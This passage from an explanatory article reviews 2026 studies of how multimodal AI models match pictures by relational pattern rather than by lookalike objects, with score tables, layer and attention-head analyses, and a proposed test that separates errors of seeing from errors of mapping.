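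### Multimodal models and the lookalike picture

Large multimodal models have since done far better on a related task in which the wrong answer looks like the samples. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two sample pictures with a made-up name such as "XXX". Both might contain three objects in the order small, large, small. The model then had to choose which of two new pictures was also an XXX. One had the same pattern with new objects, and the other reused objects from the samples but broke the pattern. A model that matched only object features would never choose the picture with the same pattern, and a model that guessed would choose it half the time.

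| Relational matches | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| InternVL3, 38 billion parameters | 100% | 98.8% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3, 1 billion parameters | 50.1% | 48.5% |

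Of the three InternVL3 models, the smallest performed at chance, the middle one mostly chose the lookalike, and the largest always chose the option that fit the pattern. Someone who tested only the two smaller models might have concluded that relational matching gets worse with model size.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini could evidently detect the pattern, since written reasoning helped them so much. Their immediate answers may reflect a preference or a different interpretation of "XXX". Minegishi and colleagues treat the choice as a bias rather than as right or wrong, because the prompt contains no instruction to prioritize the pattern.

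They also checked for a possible shortcut. The objects in each sample all had one shape, and so did the objects in the relational match, but the lookalike picture mixed shapes. When they gave the lookalike's objects a single shape too, the results for six models changed by less than two percentage points.

The task was harder when the samples shared only the number of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. Gemma-4-26B, an open model, fell from 99.7% to 57%. Miscounting could explain these errors just as well as a bias toward the lookalike.

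To see how the models reach an answer, the researchers compared the internal vectors for the four pictures at each layer. In two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models, early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and later layers grouped them by their pattern. The researchers describe this as a competition between two circuits. They also identified three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B that seemed to carry the relational answer. When the model answered immediately, switching these heads off reduced the share of relational answers from 100% to 50%. When it reasoned in writing, the share returned to 100% with the heads still off.

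The evidence from the layers seems stronger to me than the evidence from the heads. If an object circuit were competing with a relational one, disabling the relational heads should make the model favor the lookalike, and its accuracy should fall well below 50%. The researchers found the heads by comparing prompts in which the relational match was image A with prompts in which it was image B. A head that only passes on the letter of the answer could also stand out in that comparison. But removing the heads also impaired the model more than removing random heads did on grid puzzles that have no A or B.

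This test resembles the scenes that researchers used with children, where a lookalike is present but not part of the relation. The model chooses a picture without having to identify which objects correspond, so a perfect score doesn't show that it would pair the cat with the mouse.

### Telling a failure to see from a failure to map

Researchers can find out where an error arises by testing each picture alone before they ask for a match. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *GEB-Bench* with 25 abstract patterns, such as tiling and recursion. A model saw a scene and chose which of four stories had the same pattern. In separate questions, it identified the pattern of the scene and of each story from four labels.

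| Correct matches | All questions | Questions with all five items identified correctly | Scene's label supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 76.0% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.1% | 71.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 43.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7% | 41.6% | 70.5% |

The middle column would be near 100% if the models' only problem were recognising the patterns. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly labelled a scene of cubbyholes as tiling and labelled all four stories correctly, but matched the scene to a story about alternation. A rule that picked the story the model had given the same label as the scene was right 89.5% of the time.

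This is good evidence that recognition doesn't guarantee a match, but the remaining errors may not all be errors of mapping. The list of labels shows what kind of pattern to look for, and the matching question has no such list. Many scenes also fit several labels. A reviewing model accepted only the intended label for 39% of all scenes. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at the questions in which the scene and every story had one clear label, about 15% of the total. GPT-5.2 answered only 38.7% of these correctly when matching directly, while applying the rule to its labels gave the correct answer for 90.3%.

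A similar control would work for a cross-mapping, and suitable pictures already exist. *ROLECUE* (2026) contains 192 images of a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt, in 12 actions such as pushing, feeding and chasing. Either person can be the one acting, on either side of the picture. *ROLECUE* asks whether a sentence matches a picture, and includes a probe with text alone. For a cross-mapping, a researcher could combine a picture in which red pushes blue with one in which blue pushes red, and then:

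1. Show each picture alone, in separate conversations, and ask who is pushing whom.
2. Show both pictures and ask who in the second has the same part in the pushing as the red-shirted person in the first.
3. Replace the pictures with correct sentences and ask the same question.

The separate conversations keep the model from seeing its earlier answers, which would give it a list of roles. Naming the relation in the second step avoids the problem with the labels in *GEB-Bench*.

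Errors in seeing affect the scores in a predictable way. Suppose a model maps perfectly but sees the roles in each picture correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. It gives the right answer if it gets both pictures right or reverses both, which has probability

c = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.9, c is 0.82, for consistent and cross-mapped items alike. If the model instead matches by features on a fraction f of the items, its scores are

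consistent = f + (1 − f)c

cross-mapped = (1 − f)c

Poor vision lowers both scores, but the difference between them, which comes from feature matching, is still f. The coloured shirts help to keep visual errors equally common in both kinds of item, since a model is unlikely to have learned to associate red with pushing blue.

Replacing pictures with text doesn't always make a task easier. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) gave models the same layouts as images and as descriptions, and every multimodal model did better with the images. A researcher should therefore check that the model can answer "who is pushing whom?" from the sentences too. If it can, and still pairs the two people in red, its error is in the mapping or in how it interprets the question. Neutral items, such as a second picture in which a nurse pushes a farmer, can help separate these two errors, because a model that takes "the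 same part" to mean "the same shirt" would have no matching shirt to choose.
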